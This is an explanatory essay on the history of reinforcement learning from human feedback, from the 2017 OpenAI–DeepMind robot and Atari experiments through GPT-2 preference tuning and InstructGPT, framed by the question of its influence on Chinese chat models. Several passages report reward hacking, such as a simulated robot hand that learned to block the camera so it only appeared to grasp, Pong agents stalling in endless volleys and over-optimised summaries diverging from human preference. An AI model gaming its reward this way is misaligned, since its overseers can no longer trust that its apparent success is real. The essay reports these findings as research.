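# How reinforcement learning from human feedback reached Chinese chat models

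## What turns a language model into a chat assistant

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI system on people's judgements of which of its outputs is better. Researchers at OpenAI, an American AI company, and DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google, showed in 2017 that it worked with modern neural networks. OpenAI later used it as the last step in training two language models, InstructGPT and ChatGPT, and Chinese companies released their own chat assistants after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The 2017 researchers had worked on RLHF partly because they worried about AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, so how much the Chinese assistants owe to them is part of the history of AI safety as well as of chatbots. Answering that question requires some knowledge of how developers make a chat assistant.

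A large language model is a neural network that takes text and computes how probable each possible next token is. A token is a word or a piece of one. In a stage called pretraining, the developer trains the network on an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web, adjusting its internal numbers (its parameters) so that it assigns higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. The result is a base model. A program generates text with a base model by picking a probable next token, adding it to the text and repeating. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, was a base model.

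### One request, before and after

If asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might well continue with similar requests, such as to explain climate change or the big bang to a six-year-old. Kahn (2022) reported this in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”* after speaking to the OpenAI researcher Jan Leike. InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further, answered the request. Its reply began "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw", according to Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022).

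GPT-3 responded as it was pretrained to, with a likely continuation of the text. On a web page, a line like that one may well belong to a list of exercises, where the most likely next line is another exercise.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) includes outputs that show the tendency Leike described. The researchers asked GPT-3 and InstructGPT, in French, for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 returned three more requests for stories, while InstructGPT began to tell one. When asked what a list was for in a piece of code, GPT-3 turned the question into a multiple-choice quiz. The researchers chose these prompts to show the contrast between the models, but they did not select among the outputs. They also report that GPT-3 answered the code question about half the time, so it already had at least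 some ability to answer such questions but used it unreliably.

Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the same point with an example. He gave a base model from Meta the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplied George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. An assistant built on that base model named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT, similarly suggested that the extra training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining and could teach the model little that was new. Lambert accepts this view for such light training but thinks it fits less well for the newest models,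 whose developers use far more computation in the later stages.

### The usual order of training

Post-training is everything a developer does to the model after pretraining. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good answers to a range of requests, or pick out good existing ones, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but every example now shows a request followed by a helpful answer. After enough of these examples, an answer becomes the most probable text to follow a question.

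The examples can also come from another model. A company could collect thousands of ChatGPT's answers and train its own model to reproduce them. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. The company doesn't need a staff of writers or any knowledge of how the other model was trained to answer well.

For the next step, the developer collects preference comparisons, in which a person sees two answers to the same request and chooses the better one. The answers differ because the program that runs a language model usually picks tokens partly at random. Reinforcement learning would need far more comparisons than it is practical to collect, so the developer uses a limited number of them to train a reward model. This is another network, usually a modified copy of the supervised model, that takes a request and an answer and outputs a single number. Training raises the number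 for answers that people preferred and lowers it for those they rejected. The reward model can then score answers that no person has seen.

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and changes to increase that reward. Here the language model writes answers to a batch of requests, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a general-purpose algorithm that OpenAI had published in 2017 and that limits how far each update moves the model. Developers usually also subtract from the reward a KL penalty, which grows as the model drifts from its supervised starting point. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ.) They do this because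 the reward model only approximates human judgement. If the people comparing answers slightly preferred longer ones, training without the penalty would produce longer and longer answers.

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both push the model towards good answers. According to Lambert, fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate one particular answer token by token, while reinforcement learning works on the answer as a whole. A low score also pushes the model away from bad answers, which an example of good writing cannot do.

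Later developers changed parts of this sequence, and their variants recur in the Chinese papers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on preference comparisons, with no separate reward model and no sampling of new answers during training. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a variant of PPO from the Chinese company DeepSeek. PPO normally needs a value model, an extra network that estimates how much reward to expect. GRPO drops the value model and scores each answer against other answers to the same question. Replacing the reward model with a verifiable reward also became common. A verifiable reward is computed by a check, such as whether the final number in a mathematics answer matches the known solution or whether a program passes its tests. Training on verifiable rewards is still reinforcement learning, but it doesn't use human feedback.

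In the strict sense, RLHF requires human comparisons, a reward model, and reinforcement learning against that model's scores. People often use the term more loosely. Lambert notes that it has become a name for several overlapping approaches, and that in early 2023 much of the interest in post-training as a whole went by that name. A claim that an assistant "used RLHF" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which steps its developer carried out.

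### Why people compare answers

People can often judge work that they couldn't produce themselves. Someone who can't write a decent sonnet, for example, can usually tell which of two is better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) designed their method for tasks where a person can recognise the right behaviour but can't demonstrate it. Their example was controlling a robot with many moving parts and a body very unlike a human's.

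"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" gives a separate reason for asking people which of two clips was better instead of asking for a score. The researchers found comparisons "easier for humans to provide in some domains" than numerical scores, and just as useful for learning what people preferred. This is plausible for text too, since two readers may give the same answer seven and five out of ten even when both prefer it to the alternative.

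Comparing two answers is easy only if the person can tell what makes an answer good. To choose fairly between two summaries of a novel, for example, they would have to read the novel. Even on ordinary requests, the contractors who worked on InstructGPT agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. OpenAI had also told them to reward humility about what one knows, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly why InstructGPT hedged so much. It replied to one question, for example, that nobody could accurately predict what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed.

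### Two meanings of "alignment"

Researchers call this whole line of work alignment, and they use the word for two aims that are easy to run together.

In one sense, aligning a model means making it do what its users want. Ouyang and colleagues set out to train models that act on the user's intentions, including explicit wishes, such as having an instruction followed, and implicit ones, such as not being misled or harmed. GPT-3 is misaligned in this sense whenever it responds to a request with more requests, which makes it work badly as a product but endangers no one.

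The other aim is to prevent serious harm from very capable AI systems whose makers have specified the wrong goal. Christiano and colleagues introduced the problem with the example of a robot that has to clean a table. If its designer writes a simple formula for a clean table, the robot will often satisfy the formula without doing what the designer wanted. The paper connects this to wider concerns that the objectives of AI systems may not match human values. The public announcements gave safety more prominence. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) presents the work in its first sentence as a step towards safe AI, and warns that getting a complex goal slightly wrong can lead to dangerous behaviour. In DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) introduced the work by reference to the laboratory's technical safety team.

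On this evidence, the 2017 paper counts as safety-motivated research, meaning research whose authors gave preventing harm from misaligned AI as a main reason for doing it. The researchers also had a practical reason. The paper opens with the problem of how to communicate complex goals to a learning system, and they expected a solution to widen the uses of reinforcement learning.

InstructGPT combined the two aims in one product. Ouyang and colleagues conceded that their experiments did not address problems that arise only with superhuman systems, but they placed the work in a longer programme and described RLHF as a building block in several proposals for aligning such systems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told Kahn that alignment was critical to the company's mission of building AI that could do most cognitive tasks at least as well as a person.

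But these aims can conflict. InstructGPT mostly did what its users asked even where that could cause harm, and when told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Ouyang and colleagues also note in a footnote that companies already commonly fine-tuned models on human data, but to improve performance on their own use case rather than to advance the alignment of general-purpose systems. A Chinese developer could likewise adopt every step of RLHF to improve its product without sharing the worry behind the 2017 research, even if its paper used the word "alignment".

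### The four Chinese developers

ChatGPT drew many people into this field at once. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports that new preprints with "large language model" in the title or abstract rose from an average of 0.40 a day to 8.58 a day after ChatGPT's release.

Four of the Chinese developers that built chat models in this period published accounts of how they trained them:

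- Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing and developed the ChatGLM models with researchers there; its international brand is Z.ai, according to TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026).
- Baichuan is a Beijing start-up that Wang Xiaochuan, the founder of the search engine Sogou, set up in 2023.
- The Qwen team belongs to the e-commerce group Alibaba, and its models are the most downloaded open-weight family in the world (models that anyone can download and adapt), according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*.
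- DeepSeek is a Hangzhou start-up that came out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, in 2023.

The DeepSeek dates below come from the release list on DeepSeek's website (DeepSeek, 2026). The dates for the two newest models from its rivals come from *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) and *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (TechNode, 2026).

| Date | Event |
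|---|---|
| June 2017 | OpenAI and DeepMind researchers publish their method of learning from human comparisons |
| January 2022 | OpenAI announces InstructGPT |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | Zhipu and Tsinghua release ChatGLM-6B |
| September 2023 | Baichuan releases Baichuan 2; Alibaba publishes its first Qwen technical report |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-V3 |
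| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-R1 |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek releases a preview of DeepSeek-V4 |
| October 2026 | DeepSeek releases V4.1-Flash-1017 |
| November 2026 | Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max; Zhipu launches GLM-5.4 |

ChatGPT was released more than five years after the 2017 paper, and ChatGLM-6B followed less than four months later. The method was public throughout, so the dates alone cannot show whether Chinese developers were responding to the research or to the product.

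### What "decisive" could mean

The view that RLHF was the decisive thing Chinese chat assistants took from abroad combines several claims that need to be tested separately.

The laboratories' own papers are the best evidence of whether they used reinforcement learning from human feedback, though a laboratory may have used only part of the method. A developer that trains on human comparisons with DPO still relies on human judgements but does not use a reward model. Running GRPO on mathematics problems with known answers is reinforcement learning without human judgements. It also matters which model a paper describes, because a company may release an assistant first and add human feedback to a later version.

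A laboratory might carry out every step of RLHF and gain little over what supervised examples had already achieved. The clearest evidence of a gain would come from people comparing the same model's answers with and without the reinforcement learning step. In the best-known result, people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. But GPT-3 had received neither the supervised examples nor the reinforcement learning, so this comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two steps. ChatGPT had itself gone through RLHF, so a developer that used copies of its answers as supervised examples could have benefited from human feedback without collecting any.

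The hardest of the three tests to apply is whether another source would have supplied the method about as soon, because it concerns something that did not happen. Christiano and colleagues cite a long line of earlier work by other groups on learning from human ratings and rankings, and a company that wanted its chatbot to please customers had a commercial reason to ask people which answers they liked. But somebody had to make the idea work on large neural networks and then on language models, and those who did were largely safety researchers. They made little difference to Chinese assistants if the method would have arrived by another route within a few months, but a large difference if it would have taken three more years.

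## The 2017 experiment with human comparisons

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained small neural networks to move simulated robots and play old Atari video games. Their experiments did not involve language. In these standard test problems, the software supplies a reward at each step, such as points in a game. The researchers hid this reward from the agent, the program that moves the robot or plays the game, and gave it only people's judgements of which of two short clips showed better behaviour. They could still see the reward, so they could measure how well the agent had learned the hidden goal.

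### Three processes at once

The method uses two neural networks. The policy takes in what the agent observes and chooses an action. The reward predictor takes an observation and an action and outputs a number, much like the reward model of a chat assistant. Three processes run in parallel:

1. The agent acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward that the reward predictor assigns to its behaviour.
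2. People compare pairs of clips of that behaviour, each 1 to 2 seconds long. They choose the better clip, call it a tie or answer that they can't tell.
3. A training program refits the reward predictor to the comparisons collected so far.

People compared clips of the agent's behavior, their choices trained the reward predictor, and the agent then learned from the updated predictor. The policy started with random parameters, so the first clips showed a robot flailing. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from this initial stage, and the researchers asked for new ones less and less often as training went on.

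Most of the people comparing clips were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They received a one- or two-sentence description of each task and were told to choose the clip "in which better things happen". For a one-legged robot called Hopper, the better clip was the one in which it moved further to the right, with height as the tiebreaker. Contractors judging Atari clips first had to play the game for five minutes.

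### From choices to rewards

The reward predictor scores single moments, but a person judges a whole clip. Christiano and colleagues therefore added up the predicted rewards over each clip. If R₁ and R₂ are the two sums, the predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

P₁ = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

where exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. P₂, the probability that the person prefers clip 2, is 1 − P₁. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of analysing paired comparisons. Elo ratings in chess are similar: the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other.

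To fit the predictor, the researchers minimised the cross-entropy loss, which for a single comparison is

loss = −(μ₁ ln P₁ + μ₂ ln P₂)

If the person chose clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If they chose clip 2, μ₁ is 0 and μ₂ is 1. For a tie, both are ½. The researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers. The total loss is the sum over all comparisons, and training adjusts the predictor's parameters to reduce it.

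Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second. Then P₁ is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. If the person prefers the first clip, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the person prefers the second, the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31, and training adjusts the predicted rewards more strongly to match the choice.

The probability depends only on the difference between the sums, so sums of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. The predicted rewards therefore have no natural zero, and the researchers shifted and rescaled them before using them to train the policy.

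The plain formula also overestimates how reliable people are. If R₁ exceeds R₂ by 10, it predicts that a person will choose clip 1 more than 99.99% of the time, but people sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time. This lowers the 73% to 71% and keeps every prediction between 5% and 95%, so a single mistake can't dominate the loss.

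The researchers trained several reward predictors, usually three, on different samples of the comparisons and averaged their predictions. The system then sent people the pairs of clips for which the predictions differed most.

Learning from human comparisons does not require a particular reinforcement learning algorithm. The researchers used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits the size of each update as PPO does, for the robots, and advantage actor-critic for the games. A developer can therefore change the algorithm and still use human comparisons, or use the same algorithm with a reward from another source.

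### Robots, games and a backflip

The robot experiments covered eight tasks, with 700 human comparisons for each. As baselines, the researchers also trained some agents on the true reward and others on comparisons from a simulated judge that always preferred the clip with more true reward. With 700 comparisons, agents nearly matched those trained on the true reward on all eight tasks. Depending on the task, a human comparison was anywhere from half as useful as a simulated one to equally useful. On a task with a robot called Ant, however, human comparisons worked clearly better than simulated ones, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

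The human results are based on little data, however. Each comes from a single training run, while the other curves are averages of five runs. One of the researchers supplied the comparisons for two of the eight tasks.

Agents trained with 1,400 simulated comparisons did slightly better than agents trained with the true reward, which is odd because the comparisons were based only on that reward. The researchers suggested that the learned reward is easier to learn from because it also gives credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward. A reviewer for the NIPS machine learning conference found this explanation unsatisfying. In the conference version, Christiano and colleagues add that subtle changes in reward scale, or a setting that encourages exploration, may also have contributed.

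The results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. The researchers blacked out the score on the screen so that the agent couldn't read it. With simulated comparisons, agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, approached it more slowly on Seaquest and Q*bert, and never reached it on Space Invaders and Breakout. On most games, human comparisons did about as well as the same number of simulated ones, or slightly worse. On Q*bert, though, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In DeepMind's announcement, Leike and colleagues wrote that the method "failed to work at all" on Q*bert and Breakout, though the paper reports substantial improvement on Breakout with simulated comparisons.

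Human judgement helped most on Enduro, a racing game in which the player scores by overtaking other cars. An agent that acts at random rarely overtakes, so it gets few points to learn from. The contractors tended to favour any progress towards passing a car, and the agent they trained beat one that learned from the game's score.

All these tasks already had a reward function and could be solved without human feedback, so the researchers also tried behaviours that had none. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, Hopper could do one backflip after another and land upright each time. According to OpenAI, the agent gained about 70 hours of simulated experience in that time. Its researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for a backflip by hand, but the resulting backflip was less elegant. With 800 comparisons they got another robot to move forward on one leg,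 and with about 1,300 an Enduro car learned to stay level with other cars instead of passing them.

The researchers made the comparisons for these behaviours themselves. There was no true reward to measure the results against, so the evidence consists of videos. The lack of a measurement matters less for a backflip than it would for most goals, since anyone can see whether the robot has done one.

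### When the comparisons stop

Christiano and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, using simulated comparisons, to see which parts mattered. The most revealing change was to collect all the comparisons at the beginning of training instead of throughout, which made the agents perform poorly. In Pong, they sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long volleys.

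As the agent learns, it gets into situations that appear in none of the early clips, so the reward predictor's estimates of how good they are become unreliable. Leike and colleagues explain that if an estimate is too high, training pushes the agent towards the overrated behaviour, which they call reward hacking. If people go on comparing clips, they see the endless volleys and can prefer something else. Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback generally has to continue during reinforcement learning. A chat developer that collects one batch of comparisons and then trains against it for a long time faces a similar problem.

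More comparisons don't help when people can't see what is wrong. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture so that people could judge depth.

On some tasks, choosing the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most gave worse results than choosing pairs at random. Comparisons worked much better than numerical scores on the robot tasks, where the size of the reward varies a great deal, but neither was consistently better on the Atari games. The researchers would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results from single frames as from clips.

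Later tests showed that the method was sensitive to human error. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) rebuilt it with PPO and trained agents on simulated judges with various human failings. It did fairly well when the judges answered correctly, but when they chose the wrong clip 10% of the time, both this version and a newer method that usually beat it often performed poorly.

### Why the researchers did it

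Christiano and colleagues cite three works in their introduction to support their concern about misaligned objectives. Two are the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), on the danger from machines far more capable than people, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell's article "Should we fear supersmart robots?" (2016). The third, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), by a group that included Amodei and Christiano, describes ways machine learning systems can do harm that their designers didn't intend. The researchers write that being able to communicate people's actual objectives to an agent would be "a significant step towards addressing these concerns".

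Christiano's work before he joined OpenAI is better evidence of a motive than three citations in an introduction, since researchers often cite a larger problem to make their work look important. *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016) describes a project for which the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with risks from powerful technologies, had recommended a grant of $50,000. In his summary of the project, Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, warned that autonomous systems could be dangerous if they pursued an incorrect or incomplete goal, and that human control would become more expensive as they became more capable. He told Kumar that a person might need hours to evaluate a decision that a machine had made in a second. He proposed asking people only about the decisions where their feedback would most reduce uncertainty, which is also the idea behind showing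 them the clips on which the reward predictors disagree.

Christiano had described most of the method in an earlier post, Arbital's *Efficient feedback*, using the example of a system that answers questions in text. He objected to training such a system only on answers that people had written, because it would get no credit for a good answer that differed from theirs and would have to sound human even where a more mechanical style was clearer. Instead, people could rate the system's own answers, and a second model could learn to predict their ratings and train the first, with both learning in parallel. He also considered replacing ratings with comparisons, since people would have to keep adjusting their rating scale as the answers improved.

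He explained his reasons more fully in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). Since 2015 he had believed that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people rate its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and train it to take actions they rated highly. He expected simple versions of this to have problems, because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well until it was too late to correct it. He was more interested in ways to overcome these problems, but most machine learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought that training on expensive human evaluations was impractical, so they had no interest in what might go wrong later. He worked on RLHF partly to change their minds. He considered using only simulated feedback, which would have shown that training needed only a practical amount of feedback, but Amodei convinced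 him that using real people would be more persuasive.

Christiano described the same worry in his grant summary, which he wrote before there was anything to defend. He wrote this essay later, to answer critics in the AI safety community who thought RLHF had done more harm than good, and people naturally describe their early motives kindly in such a piece.

Amodei also wanted the work to be useful in the short term. According to *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), a summary of an interview from that July, he thought researchers had put most of their effort into systems that predict and act, and too little into ways of giving them complex goals. He believed this could become dangerous if prediction and action got far enough ahead. He also thought safety research should be valuable to people who don't care about long-term risks, because that keeps it grounded in things one can test. When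 asked whether companies would do such work anyway, he said they would tend to invest too little because its benefits are more long-term. He told Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that OpenAI's safety team consisted of himself and Christiano, with a third person about to join. He added that his work might even speed up AI progress a little.

Work on language began almost at once. In mid-2017 Alec Radford, a colleague at OpenAI, helped Christiano build a prototype with LSTM language models, a type of neural network older than the transformers behind GPT-3 and ChatGPT. It didn't look promising enough to scale up. Christiano had planned to finish a version for language models in the first half of 2018, a timeline he later judged about 2.5 times too optimistic. A larger team at OpenAI completed its first such project in 2019. Christiano doesn't say why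 the prototype disappointed, but it was plausibly because the language models of the time were too weak. If so, progress in pretraining did much to determine when RLHF reached chatbots.

### What was not new

Christiano and colleagues wrote that they followed the same basic approach as Riad Akrour and colleagues, who had learned a reward function from people's preferences and trained an agent on it in papers from 2012 and 2014. Akrour's problems were much smaller, with at most four degrees of freedom, while the 2017 robots had dozens. Akrour and colleagues could also assume that the reward was a simple weighted sum of features chosen by a programmer. They asked people to compare whole runs instead of the short clips used in 2017. The 2017 experiments used about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's but less than ten times as much human time.

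The method of asking for comparisons closely followed a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson and colleagues, who had also shown pairs of short segments to a judge, although their judge was simulated. Also in 2012, Johannes Fürnkranz and colleagues studied the general problem of reinforcement learning from preferences without numerical rewards. The list of predecessors also included a 2012 paper by Hiroaki Sugiyama and two co-authors on a method for controlling a dialogue system with preference learning.

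Bradley Knox and Peter Stone had trained agents on feedback from real people in 2009, with a system called TAMER. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) explains that a trainer watches the agent and marks its actions as good, bad or neutral. TAMER learns to predict these marks, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted mark. Like the 2017 system, TAMER learned a reward function from people, but it used ratings instead of comparisons and was applied to tasks that an agent can master far more quickly than an Atari game.

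Christiano and colleagues said their key contribution was scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with large neural networks) and teaching agents much more complex behaviour. Of the three conference reviewers, one called the work a trivial extension of earlier methods, another hesitated to accept it because it seemed incremental, and the third recommended acceptance and expected the paper to get a lot of attention. A survey by Zhang, Stone and colleagues also describes the paper as extending earlier preference-based methods to deep reinforcement learning.

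The reviewers were right that the components were old, but nobody had known whether people could supply enough feedback for systems that need thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues trained a reward predictor, which cut the amount of behaviour people had to review by a factor of about a thousand. They estimated that training an agent on an Atari game cost about $25 in computing and, at the US minimum wage, about $36 in human labour.

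## InstructGPT and what OpenAI and Anthropic published

In 2019 a larger OpenAI team finished a project that trained GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, on human choices. The team included Amodei, Christiano and Tom Brown, who had all worked on the 2017 experiments. Over the next three years OpenAI moved from short pieces of text to summaries and then to InstructGPT, publishing a paper at each stage.

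### GPT-2 and the KL penalty

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on four tasks. Two involved continuing a passage from a book, either in a positive tone or with vivid physical description. The other two involved summarising news articles or Reddit posts. Contractors from Scale AI, a data-labelling company, picked the best of four outputs at a time, which made better use of the time they spent reading each article. A reward model learned from these choices, and PPO then trained GPT-2 on the reward model's scores.

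Text gives a model an easy way to exploit a reward. Most sequences of tokens are nonsense, and a reward model that has seen only ordinary English may score some of that nonsense highly. When the researchers trained a model on an automatic measure of positive sentiment with nothing to restrain it, it produced lines such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" They prevented this with a KL penalty, which they took from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues. For a request x and an answer y, the reward becomes

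R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability of the answer under the model in training, and ρ(y|x) is its probability under the original model. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty lowers the reward for answers that training has made much more probable. This keeps the text readable and close to the kind of text that the reward model scores reliably.

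The method worked well for style. People preferred continuations from a model trained on 5,000 human choices to the original model's 88% of the time for positive tone and 86% for description. Training on 20,000 choices brought no clear improvement. For positive tone, people also preferred the human-trained model's continuations 77% of the time to those of a model trained with an automatic sentiment classifier, which is some evidence that human judgement captured something the classifier did not.

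GPT-2 was trained to summarize with 60,000 human choices, and it learned to copy whole sentences from the source. It did this 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles, although it also learned to skip greetings and other preambles. Contractors preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news, but they liked the first three sentences of the source even better.

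One advantage of copying is that copied sentences are usually true. When the researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from each model, 26 and 29 of the copying model's were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 from a supervised model. But the copying model had learned what the contractors rewarded, which was not quite the good summaries the researchers wanted. The researchers suspected that some contractors were simply checking for copying because it was quick. On the Reddit task, where chance agreement would be 25%, two researchers chose the same best summary out of four 61% of the time, while a researcher and a contractor agreed only 38% of the time.

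A programming error gave a more vivid demonstration by reversing the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty. Training then pushed the model toward text that people would rate worst, while its English stayed fluent. The contractors had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, so the model soon produced only such text, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem after training had finished.

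Ziegler and colleagues gave two reasons for the work. For capability, they argued that imitation alone can't correct the mistakes a model makes when generating its own text, and that automatic scores are poor substitutes for human judgement. For safety, they pointed to several proposals for supervising more capable systems that depend on people and models communicating in language.

### Summaries that people preferred

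The team blamed the copying on the quality of its data and changed how it worked with its contractors. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues stopped collecting choices continuously during training because that had made errors hard to catch. They instead sent out comparisons in large batches, trained the contractors, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the worst performers. On a sample of comparisons between two summaries, the contractors then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

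The researchers also used larger models, in the style of GPT-3, and started reinforcement learning from a model they had first fine-tuned on summaries written by Reddit users. The KL penalty was now based on drift from this supervised model. OpenAI later trained InstructGPT in the same order.

People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the Reddit users' own summaries 61% of the time. They preferred those of a supervised model ten times as large only 43% of the time. Some of the advantage came from the trained models writing longer summaries, which people tended to prefer. When length was controlled for, people still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter model to the Reddit users' about 65% of the time. The models also wrote good summaries of news articles without further training on them.

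This is strong evidence that human comparisons can improve on imitating whatever text is available, but weaker evidence against imitation itself. The supervised models learned from summaries that Reddit users had written quickly under their own posts, and Stiennon and colleagues couldn't afford to have contractors write an equivalent amount of careful examples. Part of the gain may have come from thousands of hours of careful, paid human work rather than from the use of comparisons.

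The researchers also tested how far they could optimise against a reward model by training a series of models with weaker and weaker KL penalties and asking people to judge the summaries. At first the summaries improved. With more optimisation, people liked them less even as the predicted scores rose, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preference. The reward model was also biased towards longer summaries. When a contractor had improved a summary by shortening it, the largest reward model scored the improved version higher 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time.

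Like the 2017 researchers, Stiennon and colleagues wrote that longer-term concerns about misaligned AI were part of their motivation. When a summariser invents facts, the error does little harm and is easy to catch, but they expected more capable systems to make subtler and more dangerous errors.

### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

InstructGPT had to handle any kind of request, not just summarization, so Ouyang and colleagues needed a realistic collection of requests, which OpenAI did not have. Customers rarely gave GPT-3 direct instructions because it responded to them so badly. The researchers asked contractors to write some, trained a first version on example answers alone, and released it to customers as a test in early 2021. They did most of the later training on instructions that people typed into this version through the Playground, OpenAI's web interface. A laboratory without customers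 would have found this way of collecting instructions hard to copy.

The contractors' work went into three training sets:

| Training step | Prompts written by contractors | Prompts from customers | What contractors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 outputs |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

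The written examples are less varied than the first row suggests. Contractors often wrote one instruction with several sample questions and answers, and the researchers recombined the samples to make multiple training examples.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance site Upwork. It selected them by testing how well they recognised sensitive content and how often their rankings of outputs matched the researchers' rankings. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. At least 96% of the data was in English, and the rest was in more than 20 other languages, including Chinese. During training the contractors prioritised helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness, but OpenAI reversed the order for the final evaluations.

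To make the reward model, the researchers took a 6-billion-parameter language model and replaced its last layer, which normally gives the probabilities of the next token, with one that outputs a single number. They used this size even when training the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT, because larger reward models were sometimes unstable. A contractor who ranks K outputs has in effect made K(K − 1)/2 comparisons: 6 for four outputs and 36 for nine. The loss for one prompt is the average over these pairs of

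−ln σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where y₁ is the output that the contractor ranked higher, y₂ is the other, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference in scores into a probability. This is the Bradley–Terry formula of the 2017 experiments, applied to whole answers instead of clips.

OpenAI's researchers first shuffled all the pairs of outputs together, and the reward model memorised its training data in a single pass because each output appeared in several pairs. They fixed this by training on all the pairs from one prompt together, which also took much less computation because the model had to process each output only once.

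### The full objective

In the last step, the model receives a customer's prompt, writes one answer and gets one score. Ouyang and colleagues trained it to maximise

E[r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))] + γ E[ln π(z)]

E denotes an average. The first average is over prompts x and the model's own answers y. It contains the reward model's score and the KL penalty, where π is the model being trained and π₀ is the supervised model it started from. The second average is over pieces of text z from GPT-3's pretraining data, and it rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary text well. For InstructGPT, β was 0.02 and γ was 27.8.

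If the reward model scores an answer at 1.5 and the logarithm of π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) is 20, the penalty is 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 and the reward is 1.1. An answer that scored only 1.2 but had become no more probable since supervised fine-tuning would get a higher reward. The pretraining term isn't part of this calculation because it is computed on pretraining text.

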